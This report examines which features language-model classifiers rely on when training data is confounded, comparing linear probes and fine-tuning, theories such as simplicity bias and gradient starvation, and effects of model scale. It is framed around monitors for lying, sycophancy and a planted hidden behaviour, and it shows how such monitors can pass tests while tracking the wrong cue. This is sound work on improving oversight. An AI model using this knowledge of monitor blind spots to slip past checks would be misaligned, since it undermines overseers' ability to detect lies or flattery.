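# How model size and prompting change which features language models rely on

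## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Many developers now build classifiers from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, by collecting texts, labeling each one, and training the model until its answers match the labels. The model may be able to match the labels using any of several properties of the texts. Suppose a developer wants to tell computer code from prose, but all her code has Spanish comments and variable names, and all her prose is in English. Her classifier learns to sort these texts perfectly, which it could do equally well by detecting code or by detecting Spanish. The difference shows when it is given a program with English comments and an essay in Spanish. A classifier that relies on Spanish will label the essay as code and the program as prose, while one that detects code will label both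 correctly.

Anyone who uses such classifiers to monitor AI systems for lies, harmful advice or flattery has reason to care which of the two a developer ends up with, and whether a larger model or a clearer instruction changes that.

### The grid and its conflict cells

Two properties with two values each give four kinds of text:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | in training, label X | absent from training |
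| **Prose** | absent from training | in training, label Y |

In this report, a *feature* is a property that a text can have or lack, such as being in Spanish or containing a lie. Interpretability researchers often use the word for something inside the model instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure among the network's internal numbers that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

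Training data is *confounded* when two features always occur together, so that either one predicts the label perfectly. The two combinations missing from training are the *conflict cells*. For example, if all the training examples are either non-English code labeled X or English prose labeled Y, then English code is a conflict cell. It should get label X if the label depends on whether the text is code, and Y if it depends on the language. *Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output follows one feature when another feature points to a different answer. Reliance is comparative, so a model can rely on language over code and still rely on code over politeness.

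The link between Spanish and label X is a *spurious correlation*. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the usual intuition that a spurious feature is useful in the training data but unreliable in general. It also discusses a much stricter proposal, under which a feature is spuriously correlated with the label whenever knowing that feature alone changes the odds of the label. By that standard, code would be as spurious as Spanish, since each predicts the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers mostly use these terms informally. In the looser and more common sense, whether a feature is spurious depends heavily on the developer's purpose. If she had wanted a language detector, code would be the spurious feature, even with the same training data.

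Language models also learn such links outside constructed examples. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes models that learned to associate a subject area with particular sentence patterns (frequent sequences of parts of speech). This association sometimes overrode the prompt's meaning.

### Why accuracy on similar data hides the choice

Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the classifier on it. If the held-back part has the same confound, they can't use the test to tell which feature the classifier relies on, because a pure language detector and a pure code detector both score 100%.

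A model can rely on an unintended feature and still score well on a test set that contains a few conflicting examples. Waterbirds is a standard image benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists counts for the training set, in which 4,555 of 4,795 images show a bird on its matching background. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be right 95% of the time on data like this, and many people would take it for a decent bird detector.

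The remedy is to score each cell separately. Kirichenko and colleagues trained image networks on versions of this data and measured accuracy in the worst of the four cells. It was 91.9% when bird and background were unrelated in training, 73.8% when they matched in 95% of training images, and 38.4% when they matched in all of them. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so in that cell the network followed the background more often than the bird.

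The same problem can affect safety classifiers. Suppose a developer wants to detect *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. She collects conversations from a model that flatters exactly when the user is seeking validation. Her classifier may learn to detect validation-seeking instead of flattery, and it would still pass any test drawn from the same conversations. In use, it would raise false alarms when the model gives an insecure user a candid answer. More seriously, it would miss flattery of a user who had asked a neutral question. More data from the same source won't fix this, because that model hardly ever produces either kind of conversation.

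### Three ways to turn a language model into a classifier

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its *activation*. The model's *weights*, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that determine these computations. Developers set them during *pretraining* by training the model to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text.

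*Fine-tuning* changes the weights further. The developer shows the model a passage and asks a question about it, such as whether it belongs to category X or Y. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct letter, and repeats this over many examples. Changing the weights can also change the activations, so the model can come to compute something about a passage that it did not compute before.

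A *linear probe* leaves the model frozen. The developer runs each passage through it, records an activation $h$, and fits a small separate classifier

$$p(\text{X}) = g(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the idea with a translation model. Nobody can look at the activations of its first layer and see whether the input was English or French, but a probe fitted to labelled examples can find out, and if the information isn't there the probe's error stays high. A linear probe can only reweight what the activations already hold. The developer also has to decide where to read, for instance whether to average over the whole passage or take only the last token before the answer.

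In *in-context learning*, the developer writes a prompt with a few labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, and the model continues it. This changes no weights and fits no new classifier. The examples can contain a confound, just as a training set can. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task about whether a bet was worth making, in which every example bet with good expected value had won and every one with bad expected value had lost. Larger models could use the outcome of the bet as a shortcut, and they consistently got the test questions wrong. Smaller models answered roughly at random, so they relied on neither feature, and not taking the shortcut doesn't show that they understood the task.

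### Log-odds and AUROC

To say how strongly a classifier leans one way, researchers use *log-odds*. If the classifier gives label X the probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*. Zero nats is an even chance. One nat is odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%; five nats is odds of about 148 to 1, or 99.3%. For a linear probe with two classes the log-odds are simply $w \cdot h + b$. For a fine-tuned model that answers with a letter, they are the difference between the raw scores that the model assigns to "X" and "Y". Log-odds keep differences visible where probabilities bunch up against 1: ten nats is 99.995%, which looks almost the same as 99.3% and represents a far more lopsided preference.

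In the Spanish-code case, a researcher shows the classifier Spanish prose and English code and records how many nats it gives to the answer that the text's language predicts. The researcher can then use many such tests, where features predict different answers, to fit one number per feature, called its *feature strength*.

Work on monitoring usually reports *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on where the developer sets the alarm threshold.

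AUROC depends heavily on the test set. Suppose code is the positive class and a classifier scores texts only on whether they are Spanish. Its AUROC is 1 on Spanish code against English prose. It is 0 on the conflict cells, Spanish prose and English code, because every Spanish essay scores higher than every English program. On an equal mix of all four cells, it is 0.5. Only the last two results show any sign of a problem with the classifier.

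Barez and colleagues recount a related result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built a probe from the difference between a model's activations on a "yes" and on a "no" to a question like whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated normal behaviour from a planted hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of input lying so far apart in the activations that many different directions would separate them. This helps with detecting this particular behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the probe tracks danger or something else that comes with the trigger.

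### Features that a model holds and does not use

*Decodability* is the accuracy with which a classifier can read a feature from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses that feature. Researchers usually measure it with a probe. For example, a probe fitted to all four cells of the grid, with labels for code, measures how decodable code is. If the probe is fitted only to Spanish code and English prose, it can tell them apart by language, by whether they are code, or by both, so the probe's own reliance on each feature also has to be tested.

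A model can represent a feature while barely using it. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $s$ for Spanish and $c$ for code, each +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and the model's log-odds for label X are $4s + 0.5c$. If the training data contains only Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled not X, the model classifies all of it correctly, with log-odds of +4.5 and −4.5 nats. Spanish prose gets +3.5 nats, or about a 97% chance of label X, and English code gets −3.5. The model therefore follows language when the two features conflict, even though a probe that reads only $c$ would identify code every time.

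Real networks can behave much like this. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the network that had scored 38.4% and replaced the image backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-cell accuracy rose to 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had overridden that information in its predictions. They also trained networks on composite images in which a simple digit in the top half was perfectly matched with a more complex picture in the bottom half. These networks relied on the digit and scored 0% in the worst cell. A linear classifier fitted to their final activations on balanced data could still identify the bottom picture with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. A strong enough shortcut can apparently keep a hard feature from becoming properly decodable. These experiments show a gap between what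 small image networks learn and what they rely on, but they don't measure how large that gap is in language models.

For text, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the word vectors that the models started with. In a version trained on the full data, accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4% when the starting vectors were random. These models are far older and simpler than today's, but a modern language model starts with much more information from pretraining, so we should expect it to hold more unused information. *What do your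 logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered even the correct answer when the model's output was made up.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. The evidence he reviews is mixed. Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to make predictions consistent with features that are easy to extract, but Tamkin and colleagues found mismatches between what probes read well and what mattered when they fine-tuned the model. Decodability is probably a useful clue to reliance but a poor substitute for measuring it. A low probe score is also hard to interpret, because the feature may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

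Besides using conflict cells, researchers can directly test whether a model uses a feature by deleting the probe's direction $w$ from the activation and checking whether the output changes, a technique called *amnesic probing*. If the output changes, the deleted information probably mattered, but otherwise the model may not use the feature or may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

### What "scale" can mean

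Claims that larger models rely on better features conflate at least three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining text, and the number of labelled examples that the developer uses to build the classifier. There is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect. More parameters may let a model compute features that a small one can't. More text may change which features it relies on. More labels do little to show which feature determines the label if they all come from the two confounded cells, but even a few from the conflict cells provide that information.

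Careful experiments hold some of these factors fixed. Ravichander and colleagues selected past-tense sentences, which left them with 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs, so they cut the comparison set to the same size. Full control is harder when pretraining varies. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and tested whether they preferred grammatical features or surface ones such as sentence length. The models came to represent grammatical features with little text, but to prefer them only with far more. The amount of text was the main thing that varied, but the researchers also tried smaller model sizes to keep models from memorising the small text collections. For the largest amount of text, about 30 billion words, they used a model that another team had trained, partly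 on news and web pages that the versions trained on less text never saw, so the last step of the comparison changes both the amount and the kind of text.

Two released chat models usually differ in more than size. The larger one may also have been trained on more text or more recent text, and may have gone through different *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers don't always publish these details. If the larger model doesn't rely on a shortcut that the smaller one uses, parameter count is one of several possible explanations.

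## Theories of why training favours one feature over another

When two features both predict every training label, which one a network relies on must depend on the network itself and how it learns. Researchers developed the main explanations between 2018 and 2023, almost entirely by studying image classifiers and small networks with artificial inputs. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends some of these ideas to language models.

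All the explanations start from the same procedure. The developer picks a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classifiers this is usually *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Once a network reaches a loss near zero by detecting Spanish, gradient descent has very little left to correct, whether or not the network can also detect code.

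### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions. Many researchers welcomed it because it would explain why networks that can memorise random labels still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined the idea precisely and showed that it can also be harmful.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie above a threshold and negative ones below. A "slab" feature places the two classes in alternating bands, so five bands need four pieces. Both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

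Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and 49 more complex, five-band features. They then shuffled features across the test examples to break their link to the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the linear one reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear one was absent. In another test, noise limited the linear feature to at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. Even then, the networks used only the linear feature and plateaued at about 95%.

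They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Early in training, the weights on the linear feature grow larger than those on a three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The theorem covers networks with far more weights than they need, so extra width doesn't remove the bias toward the linear feature in this setting.

This definition is hard to apply outside constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody knows, for example, how many straight pieces it takes to separate lies from true statements. Without an independent measure of simplicity, saying that a model relies on a feature because it is simpler comes close to restating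 that the model relies on it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that when two image features were equally predictive, networks typically favoured whichever one a linear classifier could read more accurately from the network before training. If this extends to language models, fine-tuning should favour the feature that a linear classifier can read most accurately from the pretrained model. The evidence Belinkov reviewed, described above, only partly supports this.

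*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as data compression. It models a classifier as a two-part message, in which one part describes the rule and the other corrects its mistakes on the training labels. The best classifier has the shortest total message. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and an average of 0.1 bits per example to correct, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no mistakes. The simple rule gives a shorter message below 9,900 examples, and the complex rule gives a shorter one above that. So the preferred feature can change with the amount of data. In perfectly confounded data, however, neither rule needs corrections, so the simple rule gives the shorter message regardless of the number of examples.

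### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network favours, and *gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism for why it learns the other features only weakly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general theory for networks trained with cross-entropy.

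Consider a classifier for Spanish code and English prose that receives a language signal three times as large as its code signal. Its log-odds for the correct label are

$$m = 3w_s + w_c,$$

where $w_s$ is the weight on language and $w_c$ the weight on code. With cross-entropy, each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its signal multiplied by the remaining error

$$e = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

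which is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong label (the $e$ on the right is the usual constant 2.718). Both weights start at zero, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first step raises $w_s$ to 1.5 and $w_c$ to 0.5. The log-odds are now 5 nats and the error has dropped to 0.0067, so the next step adds only 0.0067 to the code weight. The table compares this with a classifier that receives the code signal alone.

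| Steps taken | Error, both signals | Code weight, both signals | Error, code only | Code weight, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0063 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 2.26 |

After ten steps, the code weight is about a quarter of what it would have been without Spanish in the data. It is smaller because the language feature removed the errors that would have increased it, not because code is a poor predictor.

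Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when there are two classes and two overlapping features of unequal strength. Their proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, which is a serious simplification for networks that learn new internal features.

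Their experiments used images. In one, a network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73%. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so colour was the more predictive feature in training and some reliance on it was reasonable. They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large log-odds, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on colour alone, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still learned colour, but its weaker confidence let the digit's shape determine the answer. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, although the researchers chose the penalty's strength with access to the test environment, which a developer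 can't do when the confound is unknown.

Starvation also isn't always complete. The Waterbirds networks described earlier had learned to recognise birds even when the background predicted every label. A pretrained language model probably detects code before fine-tuning, but starvation can still leave that information only weakly connected to the answer. A linear probe is closest to the worked example because its input features stay fixed during training.

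### Predictivity and availability

In the worked example, both features predicted the label perfectly, and training favoured language because its signal was larger. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, the probability that it indicates the right label in training, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by multiplying a feature's signal (amplification) or by passing it through several random nonlinear layers (nesting).

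The *shortcut bias* is a network's reliance on the more available feature minus the reliance of the statistically best classifier for the same data. The best classifier serves as the baseline because some use of a less predictive feature can be optimal. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When a feature that was right 85% of the time was amplified enough, networks relied on it over one that was right 90% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers.

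A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a formula for the trade-off. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amplifications of the two features and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are numbers that increase with their predictivity, a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to feature 1 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A large advantage in availability can therefore make up for lower predictivity. The derivation approximates both the data and the network, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its exact size.

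Hermann and colleagues found little bias in purely linear models, which seems to contradict the worked example. I think the difference comes from the data.

The linear models were trained on noisy features, so only one weighting minimised the loss, and a model could reach it by shrinking the weight on an amplified signal. In perfectly confounded data, many weightings give a loss near zero, and gradient descent ends up at one that favours the larger signal. The result on linear models may therefore not hold for linear probes trained on such data.

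In an experiment on natural images, networks were trained on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images whose background conflicted with the label fell much faster than it would have for the statistically best classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour all raised that accuracy.

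A formula in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how the balance changes when the confound is imperfect. In a toy linear model, the spurious feature wins if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and intended features and $\alpha$ is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At $\alpha = 1$ the stronger feature simply wins. At 0.95 the spurious one needs to be about 11% stronger, and at 0.5 it can't win at all.

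A shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label outside constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with that correlation. The measure also missed shortcuts that a network learned after another shortcut.

The distinction suggests why training might favour other features over safety-relevant ones. Spanish affects nearly every word of a passage, so it has high amplification. A lie can consist of one wrong date, and recognising it requires knowing the right one, so lying has deep nesting. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested lies, and truth may be much easier to extract from a large language model's representations than from the raw text.

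### Simplicity bias in language models

Theory for language models is newer and less developed. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of how models change during training, reviews evidence that language models first learn how common each word is and then which words tend to follow which. Similarly, other networks learn differences between class averages before more complex statistics. *Position* also raises the good objection that models may favour patterns that occur very often in the data, and that those patterns may just happen to be simple. The two explanations make different predictions for a rare but simple feature, such as an odd string of characters that marks one class.

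*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of simplicity bias in transformers. It notes that a model can often predict the same text from specific phrases, sentence templates, style or topic, and argues that a low loss early in training means the model has learned the easiest of these. It proposes training a small model briefly, identifying the examples whose loss stays high, and showing the main model more of them. This can't help with perfectly confounded data if every example contains the same easy feature.

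An image researcher can mask the background of a photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that the equivalent for language modelling is unclear. Its review of earlier work found no generic solution to simplicity bias.

### Why a larger model might rely more on the wrong feature

A network is *overparameterised* when it has more than enough weights to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that such networks can do worse than small ones on examples that break a spurious correlation. They trained image networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few blond people were men. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified worst. The wide networks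 fitted the training data perfectly and had a lower average error, but their error on the worst group was above 60%.

These networks were trained with a reweighted loss, in which each group counts equally however few examples it has. The explanation depends on this reweighting, because it means that ignoring the rare group would greatly increase the loss. A small network can't memorise that group, so it has to find a pattern that works for every group. A large network can use the spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions.

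Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples break the spurious correlation, and the intended feature is noisy enough to give the wrong answer on 600. A network that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise 300 examples, while one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise 600, so training would favour the spurious feature. They proved the claim for a linear model with extra noise inputs, in which each memorised example adds to the size of the weights and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. When the groups are extremely imbalanced, the overparameterised model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, compared with less than a quarter for the small model.

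The effect of model size depends on the data and the loss. Larger models did better on the worst group in simulations with groups of equal size, and also when the researchers discarded most of the majority examples. On the celebrity photographs, discarding those examples gave a worst-group error of 15.1% using 3.4% of the data. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses training without reweighting and proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on ordinary test data, so some reliance can improve the score that developers usually look at.

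Perfectly confounded data contains no exceptions to memorise or reweight, so the memorisation argument predicts no effect of model size if both features are clean. If the intended feature is noisy, for example because annotators disagree about what counts as sycophancy, training favours the cleaner spurious feature in both small and large models.

### Why a larger model might learn more features

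In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) instead studied which tasks a model learns at all when many compete for its capacity. In the usual formula for how loss falls with scale, one term shrinks as the number of parameters grows and another shrinks as the amount of data grows. Unlimited data removes only the data term, so a small model may never learn something that a larger one does.

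To find out what the small model misses, they analysed a network with room for $N$ internal directions that has to solve a mixture of artificial regression tasks. Each direction has a utility

$$u = \pi\lambda,$$

where $\pi$ is how often its task occurs and $\lambda$ is how much the direction contributes to solving it. The best network keeps the $N$ directions with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and its directions contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Their utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A rare task with a frequency of 5% needs one direction with a contribution of 1, so its utility is 0.05. This ranks fifth, and a network with four directions will leave it out.

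Training can produce the same result through interference. When a rare example appears, a small network adjusts its weights to fit it, but the common tasks still produce large errors, and the next training steps overwrite the adjustment. In a larger network, the common tasks produce little error, so more of the adjustment survives until the next rare example. The researchers tested this by keeping a rare task's overall frequency fixed and lengthening the gaps between its appearances, which hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

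They then pretrained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text, comparison and modular addition, encoded in arbitrary tokens. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved combinations they hadn't seen in training. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with the direction that would improve the comparison task, but in the 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost unrelated.

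This is the most direct evidence here about language models, but the tasks were artificial and the models were small by current standards. Huang and colleagues say their account complements others, such as the idea that larger models learn more from each example. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation from an MIT team, in which models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

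### How the two predictions fit together

In both accounts, a larger model can retain rare examples, but the accounts differ on the effect. Sagawa and colleagues propose that the model memorises each exception separately, so it doesn't need to learn the intended feature. Huang and colleagues propose that the retained examples accumulate until the model learns the rule behind them. A developer would therefore worry about moving to a larger model under the first account but welcome it under the second.

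Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish between the features that can be decoded from a model and the features it relies on. Huang and colleagues show that larger models learn and represent more during pretraining. Sagawa and colleagues measure which feature a classifier relies on after training on a particular set of labels. A larger language model could therefore learn a good representation of lying from pretraining data that contains lies in many languages and styles, but still use Spanish as its cue for lying after fine-tuning on data in which all the lies are in Spanish.

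The effect of a better representation depends on how much the competing feature also improves. In the worked example, each feature's contribution to the log-odds is proportional to the square of its signal, so signals of 3 for language and 1 for code give language a 9 to 1 advantage. If a larger model had signals of 6 and 4, the advantage would shrink to 2.25 to 1, but with signals of 6 and 1.5, it would grow to 16 to 1. Code is better represented in both cases than in the original model, and none of these theories predicts which case is more likely for a given pair of features.

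An experiment could distinguish the accounts by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same confounded data plus a few conflict examples, then testing them on new conflict examples. If larger models merely memorise the exceptions, they will fit the added examples but fail on the new ones. If they generalise from what they retain, accuracy on the new examples should rise with model size.

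## Contests between features under fine-tuning and under linear probing

A developer with confounded data can fine-tune a language model on it or fit a linear probe to the frozen model. None of the theories above implies that the two classifiers will rely on the same feature. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, researchers tested whether they do on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with 37 features such as language, code, planted strings and lying. They set up contests between 663 pairs of features by building a training set that confounded each pair, and trained classifiers on these sets with both methods. For each classifier, they measured the *feature difference*, which is the log-odds that it follows one feature rather than the other, averaged over the two conflict cells. They then fitted feature strengths to these results separately for each method.

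### How often the two methods agree

Fine-tuning and linear probing rank the 37 features in a similar but far from identical order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.63 between fine-tuning and the *passage-averaged probe*, which reads activations averaged over all tokens. The two methods' feature differences over pairs have a Pearson correlation, which compares the values rather than their ranks, of 0.52. The researchers call the relationship weak.

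As a rough estimate, if the strengths follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.63 means that both methods rank two randomly chosen features in the same order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The pairwise figure of 0.52 gives about 67%. So a developer whose probe follows language over code should expect a fine-tuned model to do the same roughly seven times in ten. The probe is a weaker guide to how strongly the fine-tuned model will favor one feature, because differences between features under probing account for only about a quarter of the variation in those differences under fine-tuning (0.52² ≈ 0.27).

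Random variation between training runs contributes to the disagreement. Retraining a fine-tuned model on the same data sometimes changes which feature it follows, and when two features are nearly tied, about 40% of runs give the same letter for almost every passage. But this variation can't fully explain the disagreement, because each method is quite consistent with itself. A single strength score per feature predicts the winner of 92.4% of held-out pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% under probing. The fine-tuned ranking also correlates at 0.92 with the one from a larger Qwen model, so two different fine-tuned models agree more closely than fine-tuning and probing do on the same model.

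On an earlier set of 21 features, the two methods agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.87, or agreement on about 84% of pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to the features they added later, mainly planted triggers (such as a random string of characters inserted once) and safety-relevant behaviours. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of features, and adding more triggers would probably lower it further. Triggers are much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest features overall, so a developer trying to detect them probably can't avoid a strong shortcut just by switching methods.

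AI systems carried out most of these experiments, and the researchers didn't review the code in detail. They give their overall account about an 80% chance of being right, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For the passage-averaged probe, a short derivation explains most of the ranking. Let $\mu$ be the average activation over all four cells of the grid. Let $a$ be the average difference between Spanish and English passages, and $b$ the average difference between code and prose. If the two effects simply add up, the cells have these averages:

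| Cell | Average activation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | $\mu + (a+b)/2$ | training, label X |
| English prose | $\mu - (a+b)/2$ | training, label Y |
| Spanish prose | $\mu + (a-b)/2$ | conflict |
| English code | $\mu - (a-b)/2$ | conflict |

The simplest linear probe points from the average of one training class to the average of the other, so its direction is $w = a + b$, and it changes its answer at the midpoint $\mu$. Its score for Spanish prose is

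$$(a+b)\cdot\frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{|a|^2 - |b|^2}{2},$$

because the two terms containing $a \cdot b$ cancel. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. If $a$ is longer than $b$, Spanish prose therefore gets label X and English code gets label Y, so the probe follows language in both conflict cells and by the same margin. This margin is the difference between $|a|^2/2$ and $|b|^2/2$, so one number per feature is enough to predict every pair.

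Suppose $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (1.2, 1.6)$, which have lengths 3 and 2. The probe's direction is $(4.2, 1.6)$. Spanish prose lies at $(0.9, -0.8)$ relative to the midpoint and scores $3.78 - 1.28 = 2.5$, which matches $(9 - 4)/2$. Spanish code, which was in the training data, scores 10.1. So the probe gives high-confidence predictions on ordinary test data and still classifies by language when the features conflict.

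The measured strengths fit this well. A feature's strength under the probe closely tracks how far it moves the averaged activations, even for odd features such as text in capital letters or with digits in place of letters. The relationship is slightly curved, as expected from the squares in the formula. Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have little shortcut bias doesn't carry over to perfectly confounded data, where linear probes favour the feature with the larger signal, often by 5 to 20 nats.

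The derivation assumes that Spanish changes the activations by the same amount in code as in prose, which is plausible but only approximately true. Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in a trained image classifier, whose raw scores for a Waterbirds picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is only loose support for the assumption, because it concerns an image classifier's outputs rather than a language model's activations.

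It also assumes that the probe points along the difference between the class averages. This is exactly true for a classifier that assigns each passage to the nearest class average, and approximately true for a logistic probe with strong *regularisation* (a penalty on large weights), which is what the researchers used. A weakly regularised probe can correct for how much passages vary in each direction. In the example, suppose passages within a cell have a variance of 9 along the first number and 1 along the second. Dividing by these variances reduces the squared length of $a$ from 9 to 1, but that of $b$ only from 4 to 2.72. The probe then follows code, by a margin of 0.86. So the activation difference alone isn't enough to predict the winner for every linear probe.

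### Reversing the correlation

The confound could also run the other way, with the developer's training data containing Spanish prose labelled X and English code labelled Y, and the other two cells missing. For the probe, this only changes the sign of $b$. The probe's direction becomes $a - b = (1.8, -1.6)$, and Spanish code, now a conflict cell, lies at $(2.1, 0.8)$. The score is again $3.78 - 1.28 = 2.5$ in favour of language. In general, $|b|^2$ doesn't depend on the sign of $b$, so reversing the correlation can't change which feature wins.

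The size of the margin is less certain for a real probe, because training a logistic probe also sets the length of $w$. The training examples score 10.1 in the original direction but only 2.9 in the reversed one, since $a$ and $b$ partly cancel. If training scaled $w$ to give 10 nats on those examples in both cases, the conflict margins would be about 2.5 and 8.6 nats, though strong regularisation limits this rescaling.

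Fine-tuned models also usually follow the same feature whichever way the two features are paired, with clear exceptions. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the training texts were confident and happy in one class and hedged and sad in the other, but it learned confidence when they were confident and sad in one class and hedged and happy in the other. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature the model learned in the contests between sycophancy and hedging, sycophancy and remarks in parentheses, and argumentative structure and a planted string. These changes occurred almost exclusively under fine-tuning.

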